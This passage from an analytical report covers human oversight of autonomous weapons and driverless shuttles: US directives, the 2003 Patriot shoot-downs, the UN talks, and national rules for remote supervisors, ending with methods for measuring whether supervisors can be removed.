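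In November 2026, *GURU* presented a simulation of the same idea on a larger scale. The design has three layers. A slow planning layer chooses a course of action, such as attacking from the left flank, and a faster layer turns it into short movements for each aircraft. The lowest layer carries these out and reports any deviation. Fixed rules reject a plan if too few aircraft are still active or in contact, and impose a fallback if no permitted plan remains. A person would set the mission's goals and limits, handle exceptions and authorise important actions.

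The researchers counted a run as a success if at least half of one side's aircraft reached the objective. Early in training, the software succeeded in none of 256 unfamiliar scenarios. By the end it succeeded in 48% of them, and in 43% of a fresh set. A separate round of training raised the success rate from 56% to 70%, but the share of runs with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%.

The collisions happened because the software weighed the distance between aircraft against other factors, so it could allow a greater risk of collision in return for a better chance of reaching the objective. The researchers acknowledge this and say the system needs to make separation a hard limit, with an independent check, to meet the standard of their other work.

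The simulated jamming was simple as well. Jammers were fixed spheres, and each lost message was independent of the last, whereas a real enemy moves its jammers and may block every message for minutes. The often repeated figure of 200 aircraft comes from a test of computing speed, in which one processor updated all 200 about nine times a second. No person could make decisions at that rate, which supports giving people broader decisions. But the results include no measurements of a human supervisor, so they show how well the software followed a given course but not whether a commander would notice that the course had become a bad one.

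### What the US directive requires

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It classes weapons as semi-autonomous if a human is in the loop, and autonomous if the human is on or out of the loop. An autonomous weapon counts as operator-supervised if an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

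A drone that homes in on a lorry its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, because the directive includes terminal guidance onto a selected target in that category. A drone that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous. The directive states that a model of tank is a general type, not a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of tanks. Jamming can therefore move a weapon into the stricter autonomous category if it forces the pilot to make the decision early enough.

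Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before forces use them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects, not people. All these weapons still need realistic testing, trained operators and controls that the operators understand.

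The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Lawmakers have drafted a provision, summarised by ETO AGORA, that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any such waiver, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide. CSIS wants the new version to cover headquarters software that selects targets as well as the weapons. That would close a gap, since a person who approves a list of targets may have less influence over it than the software that compiled it.

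The Pentagon has moved faster in other documents. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. In the doctrine, the military describes current practice as a human in the loop starting each action, and expects to move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop. It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

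Directive 3000.09 sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and attack targets with no further human action. The "appropriate" human judgment it calls for may be a decision that somebody made before the weapon was launched. A Pentagon official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may accurately describe present practice, but the directive does not guarantee that the practice will continue.

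Monitoring after deployment is uncertain too. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But a team without a monitoring plan is unlikely to design the screens, alarms and records that a supervisor would need.

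### The Patriot crews of 2003

Exempting supervised defensive weapons from senior review makes sense only if their supervisors can prevent a wrong attack. Two shoot-downs by Patriot, an American air defence system, during the invasion of Iraq are a hard test of that assumption. Patriot detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches missiles to intercept them. Its crew can either approve each launch or let the system fire automatically unless they stop it.

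On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a radar-seeking missile and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Tornado did not respond to an automatic identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew had incomplete information about other aircraft in the area. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

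On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to later accounts, a commander told the crew to ready the launchers but did not intend to order a launch. The system was in automatic mode and fired.

A person approved the first launch and people could have stopped the second, but this did not protect either aircraft. Unlike the inattentive safety operator in Tempe, the crew that fired on the Tornado looked at the screen and checked for an identification signal, but they reached the wrong answer from the information they had. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for this kind of missile were too broad, and that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, with too little on false alarms.

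False alarms were likely to matter in this war because friendly aircraft far outnumbered real threats. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on just one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false threats beside the nine real ones. Crews that trusted it could then have been wrong about almost a third of the threats on their screens.

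The crews needed evidence that did not come from the same software, such as a voice link to someone tracking friendly flights. They also needed a rule for what to do when they couldn't get it. Holding fire would have saved the Tornado, but if the missile had been real, it might have killed the crew that held fire. The power to veto can't remove that dilemma when a crew has to decide within a minute. An operator watching a parked lorry through a drone's camera often has more time and loses little by waiting for a second opinion.

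The directive's exemption covers much the same kind of weapon. It requires the targets to be objects, but the Patriot crews also believed they were firing at objects. An army that relies on the exemption should test its crews with false tracks, failed identification signals and broken communications, and count how often they stop a wrong launch, rather than rely on the number of launches they are allowed to stop.

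### Talks in Geneva and Shenzhen

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the existing law of war applies to them. Countries have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

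In early September 2026, experts from these countries worked on a draft. Fakti.bg, again citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats removed requirements that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike and that autonomous weapons behave in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. The account relies on three people familiar with the talks.

The convention's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol. Ukraine depends heavily on drones,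 so its position suggests that an army can want more automation and still see value in common limits.

The conference agreed on a two-year process to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted that the countries had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. It urged them to act on a resolution that a UN committee approved a month earlier, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Both reactions are reasonable, because countries have moved from discussing the subject to drafting a text, but those opposed to binding rules can still block them in 2028.

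President Trump and President Xi also discussed human control of AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes a broader account from China's official news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention military decisions.

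Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks confirmed the American account of the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. Even in Bessent's wording, the commitment might change little for drones, because one general could satisfy it by ordering a major operation in which thousands of drones then choose their own targets.

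### A ban, suitable judgment or speed

Campaigners want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans.

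"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. Its supporters generally mean that a person understands what the weapon will do where they use it, has enough information and time to decide, and can limit or stop the attack. The Patriot cases support this standard, because both crews had formal control but lacked the information to use it well. They also show the risk of settling for less, since a treaty that required only human approval would have permitted the Tornado shoot-down.

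The accountability argument is strongest for weapons that search for their own targets, because the person who activates one may not know what it will hit, or when and where. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS places responsibility on the human operator and the chain of command. That rule ensures somebody has to answer for an attack, but it would be unfair to an operator who was never told how the weapon behaves near a crowded road. In that case, responsibility would belong with the officers who approved the weapon and the place where it was used.

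The United States prefers a flexible standard. A missile defence system at sea requires different human judgment from a drone in a city, and a single rule could forbid weapons that would reduce civilian deaths. American allies use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, quotes NATO's principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and British policy, which seeks "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". But the army using the weapon decides what "appropriate" means, and can lower the standard under pressure without announcing a change.

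Military arguments for adopting autonomous systems quickly focus on adversaries. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine suggests that the pace of future war and adversaries' own AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar argument when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. CSIS adds that caution has a downside, because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. It recommends gaining experience in training and exercises first, which would partly answer the objection that armies will learn from mistakes in combat.

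Speed is a convincing reason to automate when a missile will arrive within seconds, but much less so when the target is a parked vehicle and a drone can circle for ten minutes. Jamming is a different problem, since the human has enough time but no connection. An army that cites speed to justify automating every attack is applying an argument that fits its most urgent cases to many where it is weaker.

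Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, accepts in *We Shot the Wrong People* that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. He opposes them in close combat on the ground, where a figure at a window could be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. The 2003 shoot-downs suggest that there is more to confuse autonomous weapons in the air than he allows.

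In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, Ramos's snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He had good information, experience and the authority to refuse, but still made the wrong decision. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, and he wants machines to inform such decisions without making them. That is sensible if the software draws on different evidence from the people it advises. If it had relied on the same intercepts and sightings, it would probably have reached the same conclusion.

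## What the law requires of the remaining person on the road

Road law can specify who must be reachable when a shuttle runs with no staff on board, what that person must be able to do and how quickly. Shuttle companies therefore have less freedom than armies, which largely decide for themselves what "appropriate" human judgment means. Road rules vary considerably from place to place, and Germany's describe the person's job in the most detail.

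### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles on approved public roads since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909, last amended in May 2026), requires every such vehicle to have a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), who can switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor must be a natural person, so a company or computer program cannot hold the post. EU approval rules make a remote operator optional, but a shuttle with EU approval would still need a technical supervisor in Germany.

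Suppose a van blocks the lane and the shuttle could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The shuttle may not decide to break a traffic rule, so it must stop in the safest place it can and turn on its hazard lights. It then proposes a way past the van and sends the supervisor data to judge it by. The supervisor must approve the proposal if the data are good enough to judge it and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the data are too poor, the supervisor should not approve it, and the shuttle stays where it is. This rule is sensible for cases like the school bus in Austin, where the agent may not have had a clear view.

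For some problems, the supervisor can instead specify a manoeuvre for the shuttle to carry out itself. German law requires the shuttle to check the instruction and stop if following it would endanger anyone. American companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles do this.

The shuttle must be able to drive without anyone watching it continuously. Most of the supervisor's duties begin when the shuttle reports something. The supervisor must switch off the automation as soon as the shuttle signals the need, assess its status reports, and take any steps needed to protect traffic. Whenever the shuttle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers at once. Despite the title, the supervisor is mainly a decider and a responder in Koopman's terms. If the shuttle fails to notice its own mistake, none of these duties begins, so German law relies on the manufacturer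 to prevent the kind of failure Koopman considers most dangerous.

The law requires someone to be connected to the shuttle but does not require anyone to watch it. If the radio link fails, the shuttle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Both the supervisor and the passengers must be able to switch off the automation at any time.

The Act requires supervisors to act "unverzüglich" (without undue delay) but gives no response time in seconds. The vehicle must send its request early enough to leave them time to act. The Act also sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, and neither do the sections on owners and supervisors in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance that fills in the details.

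The ordinance indirectly limits how many shuttles one person can supervise by adding work to each stop. Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must find out what caused it and whether it was necessary, and must record the result. If a defect was the cause, the supervisor must drive the shuttle manually until the defect is fixed. If the stopped shuttle endangers traffic, the company must remove it from the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data.

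A detour round a van can therefore involve a decision, a call to the passengers and a written record. An applicant should include all three when timing requests, because an extra 30 seconds per answer was enough to overwhelm the supervisor of 60 shuttles in the earlier example.

### Who may do the job in Germany

The technical supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. They must also have completed the manufacturer's training for the vehicle and hold a driving licence of the right class. The authority checks their criminal and driving records, and more than three penalty points disqualify them.

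With the owner's consent, the supervisor may also staff the control room with suitable people who are not engineers but have at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade. They need the right driving licence if they approve manoeuvres or drive the vehicle manually. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and the training ends with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions.

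That annual test is a useful way to counter the loss of practice that Bainbridge described. Oddly, the ordinance requires it for the helpers but not clearly for the engineer in charge, who may have the least everyday contact with the vehicles. A careful company would test both, because an engineering degree may help someone diagnose a faulty sensor but is weak evidence that they can judge a street scene from video.

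### Three approvals

A shuttle needs approval for the vehicle, for the area where it will run and for its use on the road. The manufacturer applies for vehicle approval, usually to the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and has to supply an operating manual, a safety concept and a catalogue of test scenarios. EU type approval is an alternative to this vehicle approval.

The owner (*Halter*), the person or company that keeps and runs the vehicle, chooses the operating area and asks the responsible authority, which for most roads is a state authority, to approve it. The application must include a digital map and evidence that a supervisor can switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres everywhere in the area at all times. A short tunnel with no signal could therefore delay the whole application. The authority also checks whether the roads suit the vehicle and whether the service would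 put people in significantly more danger than ordinary local traffic does.

The authority may at first forbid the shuttle to carry passengers, much as Zurich Airport chose to do at each stage of its project. It must withdraw approval if the company can no longer guarantee that someone can switch the automation off, or no longer has qualified staff. The owner must also report every change of supervisor to the authority without delay.

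The last approval is the vehicle's registration, which requires the other two approvals and liability insurance. A company that carries passengers commercially also needs a passenger transport permit. A company that satisfies the ordinance probably meets most of the conditions for that permit, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

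Test vehicles instead need a testing permit, and a physically present technical supervisor must monitor them at all times. Trials such as Hamburg's may therefore have more staff than the law would require of a regular service. On 27 April 2026 the Federal Motor Transport Authority told the research service that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. Authorities thus had little experience of applying the rules to a regular service.

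### Who pays after a crash in Germany

The owner is liable for injuries and damage that the vehicle causes in operation, even if the owner did nothing wrong. The main exception is force majeure, which does not normally cover a software fault. An injured person can claim directly from the owner's insurer. For automated vehicles, lawmakers doubled the limit on liability for injuries to €10 million.

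German law makes it harder to hold a technical supervisor liable than a driver. It presumes that a driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but a person who sues a technical supervisor has to prove that the supervisor intentionally or negligently broke a duty. A separate 2025 ordinance permits remote driving and treats it as driving a vehicle, so the presumption of fault would probably apply to remote drivers too. A company that gives one employee both jobs should explain this difference to them.

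The manufacturer is liable for defects, including design errors and inadequate instructions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether software counted as a product. A new EU directive defines software as a product and makes defects in technically complex systems easier to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law.

Suppose the supervisor approves the shuttle's route round the van, and the shuttle hits a cyclist. The owner's insurer compensates the cyclist without waiting for a decision on who was at fault. That insurance must also cover the supervisor, so if the software should have detected the cyclist, the insurer would normally try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The parliamentary researchers warn that claims against manufacturers often fail because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to data.

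The Act requires the owner to store the number and times of approved manoeuvres, the delay and bandwidth of the connection, and any commands sent to the vehicle. People with a legal claim after a crash may ask for the data they need, and the authorities may demand it for their checks. A German regulator could use these records to work out much of what the American companies would not tell Markey about how often their staff intervene.

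### Switzerland requires somebody to watch

Switzerland's ordinance took effect on 1 March 2025. Sauvain reports that the operator who has to monitor a driverless vehicle in real time must be in Switzerland, so Waymo could not use its centres in the Philippines for this job.

When the operator takes manual control remotely, the law treats them as the driver. Otherwise, the owner carries most of the civil liability, because general Swiss traffic law makes the owner of a motor vehicle liable without fault. There is no standard mandatory training for operators. The minimum requirements that researchers proposed for the federal roads office include compulsory certificates and simulated emergencies, but these are still recommendations.

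The researchers also tested how much delay remote drivers can tolerate in slalom and parking manoeuvres at up to 6 km/h. Drivers coped with delays of up to 850 milliseconds, during which a vehicle at 6 km/h moves about 1.4 metres. They could still manoeuvre at 1,000 to 1,250 milliseconds, but had to concentrate harder. The result supports using remote driving to free a stuck shuttle at little more than walking pace, but not to drive one along its route. The researchers know of no tested concept for higher speeds.

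Continuous monitoring makes the Swiss service more expensive, but it lets the operator notice mistakes that the vehicle does not report. Reactions in the Coventry simulator were slow, so a Swiss operator would more often prevent a second collision than the first.

### California's deadlines

New rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026 distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed both definitions to follow the SAE's after companies objected to its earlier wording, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

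In California, remote drivers need a special permit. The first draft of the rules would have required one for remote assistants too. Under the final rules, assistants do not need a permit but must hold an ordinary driving licence and meet training standards, according to law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*. This lighter treatment depends on the distinction between drivers and assistants, which Koopman rejects. The agent whose wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin would have counted as an assistant in California.

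The licence may come from another country, so staff may work abroad. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, also lists what both remote drivers and remote assistants must be able to do: immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from the emergency services. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. Remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit, which is hard to defend when California limits taxi drivers to 12 hours a day.

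Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know what is happening around the vehicle. The 30-second limit applies to calls made on a dedicated telephone line or over the vehicle's voice link, but not to the vehicle's own requests for help.

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 shows why officials wanted a deadline. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times that day for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

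A small control room could struggle to answer emergency calls quickly even on an ordinary day. In the example with 60 shuttles, the only supervisor is busy 75% of the time. If the supervisor finishes each request before picking up the phone, about 54% of emergency calls would wait longer than 30 seconds. With two supervisors the share falls to about 10%, and with three to under 2%. Letting calls interrupt other work whenever the shuttle concerned can wait safely would cost less than adding supervisors, but someone who is driving remotely can't stop to answer, so a second person must be free to do so.

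Emergency officials can also close an area by sending companies an electronic message. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives companies two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. The deadline covers only sending the instruction, so a vehicle in a traffic jam may take longer to get out. A supervisor with one shuttle could send it by hand, but a large fleet would need software to pass the order on and someone to deal with the vehicles that cannot move.

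If a vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the police can send the manufacturer a notice. The manufacturer must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer reports danger. The rules set no fine for a notice, but the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, operating area or hours. Ordinary negligence and product liability law still determines who pays for an injury.

California also ended its reports on how often automation disengages and replaced them with others, including one on vehicles that get stuck in a traffic lane until somebody drives them away. These reports will show how long a shuttle blocked a road and whether it delayed an ambulance. They won't cover any case in which an assistant's answer was enough to get the shuttle moving.

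An applicant must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a regular service, and must meet test-mileage and safety-case requirements along the way. Large automated buses are still banned. Public bodies and private universities may use buses of up to 14,000 pounds (6.4 tonnes) with room for up to 15 people, including any attendant, so Stavanger's 52-passenger bus would not qualify.

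### Britain's licensed operators

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the main duty to a company. If nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The Act leaves detailed conditions to later regulations, so it does not set how many supervisors an applicant must hire or how quickly they must respond. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

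A separate company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for the way the vehicle drives. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates anyone a vehicle injures while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

### What the UN regulations leave out

The two UN texts adopted on 24 June 2026 are about the vehicle and its manufacturer. The central test, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), is whether the manufacturer can show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. The manufacturer must use simulation, track tests and road tests, and present the results in a safety case. Auditors must also check how the manufacturer manages safety over the life of the system. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

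The same forum amended about 90 older regulations so they also work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. This should help manufacturers of small shuttles.

The first versions of the UN rules largely leave out remote staff. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group listed remote assistance in May 2026 among the subjects these versions do not address, and it wanted three more years for its remaining work. A UN approval will therefore be evidence about the shuttle's driving, but an applicant will still have to look to national law for the number, training and powers of its supervisors.

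A vehicle may still rely on human help to meet the UN rules. The system needs a way to respond when a police officer tells it to pull over or avoid a road. Britain proposed guidance that would let manufacturers meet this requirement through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive. Under that guidance, a vehicle could count as performing the entire driving task while depending on a person to understand a police officer.

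### Duties for a shuttle that never needs driving help

Even if a shuttle's software never needed a person's help with driving, German law would still require the owner to arrange a check every day before service. The check would start with a short test drive and cover the brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors. The shuttle would also need a full inspection every 90 days and an official roadworthiness test every six months. A supervisor would have to stay connected, and speak to the passengers if one of them switched off the automation.

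However rarely a shuttle made a mistake, California would still require someone to answer the emergency services within 30 seconds and the company to send its vehicles away from a closed area. Swiss law would still require an operator to watch the shuttle.

These duties require a minimum number of staff, which better software cannot reduce. A shuttle that runs 18 hours a day needs someone available for 126 hours a week, which is more than three full-time jobs before counting holidays and illness. Several small services could share a control room to spread the cost. In Germany, the shared staff would need the manufacturer's training for every model they supervise, so buying the same model would help.

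The table compares the rules for regular service, not testing.

| Place | Role | Continuous watching required? | Limit on vehicles per person | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Technical supervisor | No, but the link must work | No number in the Act or the main rules on supervisors | Owner without fault; supervisor if negligent; manufacturer for defects |
| Switzerland | Operator | Yes, in real time and from within Switzerland | Several when monitoring; one when assisting or driving, according to the researchers | Owner without fault; operator counts as the driver while steering |
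| California | Remote assistant | No general duty stated | None stated, but emergency calls need an answer within 30 seconds | Whoever is at fault under ordinary negligence law; manufacturer for defects |
| California | Remote driver | Yes, while driving | One at a time in practice | As for assistants, with more direct responsibility for the driving |
| Britain | Licensed operator (a company) | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Insurer pays first and can recover from whoever was at fault |
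| UN regulations | None defined for remote assistance | Not covered | Not covered | Left to national law |

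## Deciding whether the person can be removed

The law sets a minimum staff for a driverless service, and the company that runs it has to decide how many more people it needs. Removing the person can mean four different changes: taking them out of the vehicle, ending continuous watching, ending live help on request, or leaving nobody responsible. Asking whether a vehicle is "ready" therefore doesn't help much. Evidence for one change may be useless for the next. For example, a year of smooth supervised rides is weak evidence about rides that nobody watches.

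### Four questions for each change

The company can work down the table, asking the same four questions about each change, and go no further than the last change for which it has good answers.

| Change | What does the person catch now? | What happens if no one answers? | What new harm does the person cause? | What evidence settles it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on board | Falls, jammed doors, and dangers the software has missed | Passengers wait for field staff | Needless takeovers, some of them abrupt | Runs in which the operator can only order a stop, then runs with no one on board |
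| No continuous watching | Trouble that the vehicle does not report | The vehicle carries on with its mistake | Needless stops | A trial that counts the problems a watching supervisor notices and the vehicle does not |
| No live help on request | Questions the software cannot settle, and calls from passengers or police | The vehicle stays where it stopped, or a drone follows its programmed response | Wrong or late answers | Trials in which staff leave requests unanswered |
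| No responsible person | Bad decisions about where, when and whether to operate | Nobody corrects the fault or compensates the victim | Decisions that put cost before safety | No trial alone, because the question is also legal and moral |

Companies often reply that a vehicle stops when it doesn't know what to do. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on minimal risk conditions, discusses incidents in which emergency crews had to get remote help for a failing vehicle or disable its automation by hand. In effect, the company had passed the supervisor's job to the crew. A complete answer therefore covers where the vehicle stops, who moves it and how long that takes.

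The harm that supervisors cause is easier to measure while somebody is still on board. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) examines remote driving with a safety driver in the car, who could override the remote driver by using the pedals or turning the steering wheel. Each override marks a moment when the safety driver disagreed with the remote driver. A shuttle company could record such disagreements before it removes its own onboard operators.

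A company could test whether continuous watching can end by having supervisors keep watching but step in only when harm is close. The supervisors would log every problem they noticed, and engineers would compare the log with the shuttle's requests for help. Nobody would catch the problems that appear only in the supervisors' log if continuous watching ended. An empty log is encouraging only if the supervisors were paying attention, so the company should stage a few problems on a closed track and check that the supervisors notice them.

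The answers can differ along a single route. A shuttle might need no watching on a quiet service road but a lot at a tram crossing. The company should also decide beforehand what would make it put the person back. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows the regulator to require a test driver or support staff in the vehicle again under certain conditions. The company can put someone back at short notice only if it still employs people who know how to do the job.

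### Why intervention counts mislead

The obvious evidence is how often people intervene, but this count includes interventions that nobody needed, even though companies like to present a fall in it as progress. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla drivers said they took over before the car had carried out a manoeuvre because they felt uncomfortable or did not trust it. One driver recalled a companion saying that the car would have turned, "but it looks scary". Trained operators may be calmer, but they also have good reason to act early, because someone could be hurt while they wait to see whether the software can handle the situation.

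The count also leaves out interventions that should have happened. If an operator overlooks a danger and a cyclist swerves in time, the count doesn't change. Inattentive operators therefore make the software look better than it is. The operator in Tempe who watched television would have recorded few interventions before the crash.

A company can also lower the count by choosing easier roads. Suppose a shuttle needs five interventions per 1,000 km in the town centre and one on the ring road. If it drives half its distance in the centre and half on the ring road, the average is three. If the company cuts the centre's share to a tenth, the average falls to 1.4, although the software has not changed.

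The definition of a handover can affect the reported rate as much as the roads do. In California, Waymo reported about one handover every 13,200 miles in 2019. Waymo's researchers used a broader definition for its cars around Phoenix that year, counting every time a car left automated mode for any reason. Their results imply at least 27,000 such events in 6.1 million miles, or an average of at least one every 226 miles. The roads differed, but the definition probably accounts for most of the gap.

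California has since replaced its disengagement reports. Manufacturers must now report every time a test driver takes over because a failure prevented the automation from driving reliably, "irrespective of the results of simulations". A company cannot leave out a failure just because its simulator predicted a harmless outcome. Somebody at the company still has to judge which takeovers followed a failure, so the new count also depends on interpretation.

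### Replaying an intervention

A better use of an intervention is to ask what would have happened without it. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo did this for its Phoenix cars:

1. Engineers load the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover into a simulator, together with its sensor recordings. The simulator runs the same software version as the car did.
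2. The software drives the simulated car for a few seconds. The engineers check whether the car's path overlaps with the recorded position of anyone else.
3. If it does, they replace the other person's recorded movement with a model of how a human would respond to the simulated car.
4. If the two still collide, they estimate the severity from what the car hits, the speed and the angle.

The third step prevents false crashes in the replay. In one hypothetical case, a car begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and brings the car back up to speed, so the driver behind never brakes. If the replay kept that driver's recorded movements, it would show them running into the slower simulated car, but a real driver would probably have slowed down too.

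The operators seem to have prevented collisions, even though more than 99.9% of their takeovers led to no contact in simulation. With operators on board, the cars had 19 contacts with vehicles or people, including very minor ones. The replays suggest that there would have been 46 without the takeovers. None of the contacts, real or simulated, seemed likely to cause severe injuries. The software is seven years old, so the numbers don't describe Waymo's present cars, but they do show that a tiny share of takeovers can prevent more than half of the collisions that would otherwise happen.

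The result depends heavily on how the simulation models other people's behavior. In one replay, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a halt, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The researchers had assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, and a more alert driver might have avoided the collision. Waymo's models also gave a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". A regulator could reasonably ask Waymo to run each replay with a range of reaction times.

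Replaying takeovers cannot reveal dangers that the operator missed, so engineers should also replay near misses and random stretches of ordinary driving. For remote assistance, they can run each request once with no answer and once with a wrong answer. The second run would test whether the software rejects mistakes like the one in Austin. Most shuttle companies would need the manufacturer to do this work, so their purchase contracts should guarantee access to the data.

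### What an injury-free record proves

Suppose injuries occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per kilometre. The chance of having none in *n* kilometres is then e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an injury-free record, set that chance at 5%:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate. At any higher rate, the chance of recording no injuries would have been less than 5%. The table applies the formula to several distances and shows how long Tallinn's shuttles would take to cover them at 1,000 km a week.

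| Distance without an injury | Highest rate still plausible | Time at 1,000 km a week |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 km | One injury per 5,000 km | 15 weeks |
| 80,000 km (50,000 miles) | One per 27,000 km | 1.5 years |
| 161,000 km (100,000 miles) | One per 54,000 km | 3 years |
| 3 million km | One per million km | 58 years |

The first row is roughly the distance that Zurich's buses had covered before their operators left. Even if nobody was injured over that distance, the record cannot rule out a rate of one injury every 5,000 km. The true rate may be far lower, but the distance is too short to show it. The buses also had operators on board, so the record reflects the bus and the operator together.

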